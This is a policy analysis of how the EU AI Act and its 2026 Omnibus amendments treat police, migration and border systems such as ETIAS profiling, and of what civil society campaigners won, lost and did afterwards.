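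The rule on urgent use does favour the police. Article 46(2) lets them start using a system that nobody has checked and apply for authorisation during or after use. If the supervisor refuses, they must stop and discard the results. Statewatch doubts that any existing AI could deal with such an emergency. Software that searches drone footage for a missing child might, so the better objection is that the Act defines urgency only loosely.

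The dispute over supervisors concerns "sensitive operational data", which Article 3(38) limits to data about criminal offences whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The article doesn't say who decides what qualifies, so the police can leave information out of their reports. Statewatch also argues that police and migration authorities can restrict supervisors' access, but Article 78(3) mainly limits what supervisors share with each other and the Commission. It requires them to consult the police force, not to get its consent. A national supervisor with security clearance must get immediate access to technical documents kept on police premises. EU data protection law for the police separately guarantees supervisors access to all the personal data they need.

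Lack of funding may be a bigger obstacle, because data protection authorities will usually supervise these systems and 80% of them lacked sufficient funding in a 2021 study that Statewatch cites. The amending law also complicates supervision. Equality bodies and similar institutions now request documents under the Act through the supervisor. Where a company builds a police system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office appears to supervise the company, while the national authority supervises the police.

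### A traveller and ETIAS

A Brazilian nurse who wants to spend a short holiday in Portugal doesn't need a visa, but once ETIAS starts she will have to apply for permission to travel. Under the screening rules that Kilpatrick and Jones criticised in 2022, the system will compare her traits, including her sex and level of education, with risk indicators.

She doesn't need protection yet, because ETIAS isn't running. *ETIAS: October launch of EU travel permit now unlikely* (Rowland, 2026) reported in mid-October that ETIAS had no launch date and was unlikely to start in 2026. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) traces the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new register of border crossings.

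Even when the Act starts to apply, it may not cover the profiling. Software that only carries out rules written by people isn't AI under the Act, so if Frontex staff write the indicators by hand, the comparison may fall outside it. But a 2022 study for Frontex and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, explored machine learning that would find risky "clusters" of travellers in past data and flag deviations from normal behaviour, and such a system would clearly be AI. The study was presented as research and did not commit the agencies to using any of this.

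The ban on crime prediction would then apply from the first day, even though the nurse is in Brazil. The signatories of the statement on the guidelines wanted the Commission to declare ETIAS risk assessments illegal under the ban. The ETIAS indicators resemble the Commission's own example of a banned terrorism predictor. But ETIAS also looks for irregular migration and epidemic risks, which aren't crimes as such, and a match doesn't decide the application. So the ban might cover part of the system at most, and possibly none of it.

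AI components on the market or in use before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply with the high-risk duties. For later components, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. Another postponement of ETIAS could therefore bring the nurse better protection sooner. But it is unclear whether a contractor that delivers finished software to eu-LISA before August 2027 has already placed it on the market.

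If Portugal refuses her application, she probably can't demand an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, because she is outside the EU and the refusal keeps her there. The ETIAS regulation gives her separate rights. An official must assess her individually, the indicators may not be based solely on her age or sex or reveal her race or religion, and the refusal must state its legal ground. She can appeal in Portugal, but she would have to do so from another continent, and she may learn that she counts as a security risk without finding out which indicator she matched.

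### Whether other law closes the gaps

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. He told Investigate Europe that an exception in the AI Act doesn't make a practice legal, because constitutions and other national laws still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and social issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that oversight mostly starts after a violation. The people affected are often not in a position to complain, or don't trust anyone to take a complaint seriously.

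Ekker is right about the law, because the Act leaves data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights in place, and the judgment on passenger data shows that courts will enforce them against security measures. But Van Brakel's point about timing also holds. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, which Statewatch cites, the European Court of Human Rights condemned Moscow police for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester, but it did so in 2023, nearly four years after his arrest.

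Governments can also change the other laws. The EDPS found that Europol was keeping huge amounts of data on people with no established link to crime. It admonished Europol in 2020 and, in January 2022, ordered it to delete such data. That June, the Parliament and the Council changed Europol's rules so that it could continue.

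## What the campaigners concluded about their results

The groups that campaigned on the AI Act generally saw it as a partial success that failed on migration. Statewatch signed their main statements but was not in the small group that steered the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition. Its organisers came from the digital rights group Access Now, the racial justice group Equinox, EDRi, and PICUM, a network that works with undocumented migrants.

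### Demands and outcomes

In December 2022, before the Parliament voted on its position, more than 160 organisations and 29 individuals signed a joint statement, Statewatch's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*. They wanted the Act to ban four uses of AI in migration control: forecasting used to stop people moving, automated risk profiling, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and remote biometric identification at borders and around detention centres. They also asked for a longer list of high-risk systems, no special treatment for the EU's shared databases, and public registration of AI that authorities use in migration control.

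A second statement, Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations*, followed in September 2023, during the trilogues. Its 115 signatories added demands on policing and national security. They wanted to ban all remote biometric identification in public, live or from recordings, and all crime prediction, including predictions about places. An annex went through the draft article by article and noted where the Parliament's text already met their demands.

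| Demand | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification in public | Yes, without exceptions | Yes, with exceptions for police |
| Ban on crime prediction | Yes | Only where the prediction rests solely on a profile or personality traits |
| Ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards | Yes | No |
| Ban on exporting systems that are illegal in the EU | Yes | No |
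| Bans on risk profiling of migrants and on forecasting used to stop them | No | No |
| Migration forecasting as high-risk | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments for fundamental rights | Yes | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Public register that includes police and migration systems | Yes | Only in a closed part |

The impact assessments are probably the clearest win, because the Commission's proposal didn't require any. Public authorities must now assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the wider civil society coalition scored the Act against its demands and was unsure how much these assessments would achieve. Authorities must list the risks, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to decide whether those risks are acceptable. A duty to consult affected people was dropped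 late in the negotiations. Police and migration authorities don't have to publish even a summary of their assessments.

The coalition also says that it persuaded legislators to make public authorities register the systems they use. The Commission had planned to make only providers register their products. A provider's entry shows that a product exists, but not which authority has bought it. The public cannot see either kind of entry for police and migration systems.

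Fair Trials, a criminal justice group, had called for a ban on crime prediction since 2021. Its legal officer, Griff Ferris, called the result "a small victory" in *Partial ban on 'predictive' policing and crime prediction systems*. The ban leaves out software that police use to predict where crime will happen, which Fair Trials considers just as discriminatory.

The campaigners won the Parliament's support on emotion recognition, but Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* reports that pressure from member states later removed policing and migration from the ban.

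The Parliament's text did not include the bans on profiling migrants and on using forecasts to decide where to stop them. Access Now writes that even the Parliament was reluctant to prohibit the most dangerous uses at borders. The September 2023 annex supports this, since it cites the Parliament's text for most of the bans it proposes but not for these two.

The campaigners may have won slightly more than their scorecard shows. It says the high-risk list omits fingerprint scanners and other non-remote biometric identification. But the Act's list includes systems that detect, recognise or identify people in migration control, except those that check travel documents. That seems to cover a scanner that uses AI to establish who someone is, and perhaps a drone that uses AI to spot people near a border. In the scorecard, the campaigners also regret that public interest groups can't complain to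 supervisors, although Article 85 lets any "natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement do so.

### The verdicts

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition responded to the Parliament's final vote on 13 March 2024 with a joint statement, Access Now's *A dangerous precedent*. It called the Act's creation of a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities perhaps its most harmful aspect. The phrase describes the secrecy rules well but the rest of the Act less well, because the main high-risk duties still cover police systems. The statement also said that the bans "do not extend to the migration context". That is too sweeping, since the ban on scraping facial images also binds border agencies.

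Chris Jones treated the Act itself as less important. In a comment in EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024), he said it "fits into a much older story" of EU governments and agencies violating the rights of migrants and refugees. He expected the Act to work together with new asylum and migration laws, and asked civil society to "mitigate the worst effects" of all of them. On this view, better drafting of the AI Act would have had only a limited effect.

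The coalition's organisers sounded more positive when the European AI & Society Fund interviewed them later. Alyna Smith of PICUM was proud of the Parliament's position, which she said reflected many of their demands to regulate harmful technology and, in some cases, ban it. This is compatible with Access Now's complaint about the Parliament, because most of what the coalition won there on migration was regulation rather than bans. Smith called the final text "a disappointment in many ways" but thought the groups had gained a shared analysis and a basis for later work.

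### Why they think they lost

The March statement blames pressure from member states, police and the security industry. The Council's papers support the claim about member states, and the police certainly lobbied too, but the statement offers no evidence about the security industry.

Campaigners also blame the closed negotiations. Fair Trials calls the trilogues "opaque and convoluted", and says an early Council compromise on crime prediction was so vague that it would have banned no system then in use. Secrecy could help explain why emotion recognition at borders was not banned, since governments didn't have to defend that choice in public. It can't explain the missing bans on migration profiling and forecasting, because those had already failed in the Parliament, which votes in public.

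Caterina Rodelli of Access Now gives a more basic reason, a double standard on human rights for migrants. She contrasts the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, with the regulation that links the EU's migration databases and allows much wider collection and sharing of data. The comparison is imperfect because the GDPR protects migrants too. Emotion recognition is a better example, since the AI Act bans its use on workers but not on asylum seekers, who can hardly refuse it. But many exceptions cover ordinary policing, which affects citizens too, so attitudes to migrants can't be the whole explanation.

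Rodelli also criticises fellow campaigners. She says that some people in the digital rights field, like EU policymakers, claimed that "migration is not a digital rights issue" and that it was not a priority in the AI Act. She doesn't name them. Many digital rights groups signed the 2022 statement, but signing takes little effort and doesn't show what an organisation raised in its meetings with legislators. Her account plausibly describes how campaigners divided their time. It is much less clear whether more attention to migration would have changed the outcome, given how firmly governments held their position.

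### The case that campaigning worked

EDRi had been more positive about the campaign's effect on the Commission's 2021 proposal. According to EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses*, several Commission staff said, publicly and privately, that Article 5 would not have existed without civil society. EDRi points out that the proposal contained prohibitions, while the Commission's earlier policy paper did not. It also mentions a letter from 116 members of the Parliament calling for red lines.

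The staff are unnamed, and officials have reasons to flatter the groups they deal with. EDRi gives part of the credit to a European citizens' initiative against biometric mass surveillance, a formal petition that needs a million signatures. Pressenza, a news agency, reports that the petition collected only 78,092 signatures. It may still have drawn attention to the subject, as EDRi says, but it did not show mass support. The claim also concerns the first draft, which banned far less than the final Act.

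The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* describes "tangible victories" in the Parliament on biometric identification, emotion recognition, crime prediction and impact assessments, though some of them didn't last. The report's findings come from the campaign groups' own reports of April 2023, before the Parliament's plenary vote and well before the trilogues. The Fund finances many of these groups, so both the Fund and the groups had an interest in showing that the grants had worked.

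The order of events is better evidence of the campaign's influence. Campaigners asked for impact assessments and a ban on crime prediction, the Commission's proposal had neither, the Parliament added both, and versions of both became law. In the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, AlgorithmWatch attributes the impact assessments and the transparency duties for users of high-risk systems to advocacy. That seems likely, but some members of the Parliament wanted these measures anyway, and nobody can say how they would have voted without the campaign.

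Both explanations can be true. Campaigners probably influenced the Parliament, and governments then protected police and border agencies in the trilogues. The protections that survived best, such as impact assessments, were general ones to which negotiators could add an exception for the police.

### What they changed afterwards

The organisers planned to build closer ties with migrant-led groups, and named the Greek Forum of Migrants and International Women* Space. Both had already signed the 2022 and 2023 statements, but the coalition now wanted to be "accountable and useful" to them. It also planned to document harm from AI systems, which the closed register will make harder. This would address a weakness, because much of the argument in 2022 and 2023 was about what systems might do.

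Other groups turned to the Commission's guidelines on the bans. In ARTICLE 19's *Human rights must be at the heart of the upcoming Commission guidelines*, campaigners asked the Commission to treat developing live identification systems for export as banned. They also wanted it to clarify that people don't actively take part in a scan just because police have put up a poster. EDRi's *One year of the AI Act* complains that the consultation lasted only four weeks but finds the guidelines generally good on fundamental rights. It credits them with closing a "dangerous loophole" over what counts as national security. That credit is too generous, because guidelines can narrow how authorities read an exclusion but can't remove it from the law. EDRi still lists exports among the gaps.

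National law gave campaigners another opening, because police can use live biometric identification only if national law allows it. EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) announced a guide with more than ten opportunities for advocacy, and EDRi later called for complete national bans. Hungary instead passed a law in 2025 allowing facial recognition at banned marches. EDRi says that EU lawmakers did not intervene. In an open letter that September, published by epicenter.works, Statewatch and 30 other organisations warned that almost no member state had passed the necessary laws and appointed its supervisors. The bans were in force, but most countries had nobody clearly responsible for enforcing them.

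The coalition did not include litigation among the next steps in its March 2024 statement, although litigation has worked before. The Belgian Ligue des droits humains, which signed both joint statements, brought the case that led to the 2022 judgment on air passenger data. But court cases are slow, and they need someone who knows that a system has affected them.

The Act also provides for an Advisory Forum through which outside groups can advise the Commission. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later, Statewatch and others complained in their *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that the Commission still hadn't announced the members. They argued that without the forum, influence depends on contacts in Brussels, which groups working with affected communities often lack.

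### Defending a law they had criticised

From mid-2025 the same groups had to defend the Act. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), Statewatch and 42 other organisations opposed any delay or amendment. They pointed to the EU's first "omnibus" package, which was meant to simplify corporate sustainability rules but, in their view, had gutted them. They also argued that industry was largely responsible for the late technical standards it now cited as a reason for delay.

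The groups took this position because of who would control the amendments, even though removing the national security exclusion or adding bans on migration uses would also mean amending the Act. In 2023 they had an ally in the Parliament and still lost most of their demands on migration. By 2025 the Commission wanted lighter rules for business, so a reopened text was more likely to lose protections than gain them. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), ECNL remains critical of the Act but wants to keep its "few hard-won safeguards". EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with eight other organisations, adds that the Act already has a procedure for reviewing the bans every year.

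The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 anyway. The campaigners' main success was that the Parliament and the Council both refused to drop self-exempted systems from the register. ECNL credits civil society for this, though independent public authorities joined the appeal in EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The impact assessments also remained. But providers no longer have to list the countries where a self-exempted system is on sale, and the delay to the high-risk duties was adopted.

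EDRi and its partners asked the Parliament to reject the whole package, but the Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Omnibus's two new bans, on abusive sexual material, complicate the case against reopening the Act because they show that legislators could add prohibitions quickly when they wanted to. EDRi calls this a "selective recognition of harms", since the same legislators did not ban emotion recognition in policing and migration. Migrants got no new ban and a longer wait, which supports the campaigners' guess about what reopening would bring them.

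A second proposal, on data protection, could affect them more. In July 2026 it still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). It would narrow what counts as personal data under the GDPR, from which the AI Act takes its definition of profiling. ECNL fears that developers could then say that their software handles no personal data and therefore profiles nobody. A provider cannot exempt a listed system that profiles people, so the change might allow exemptions that are now barred.
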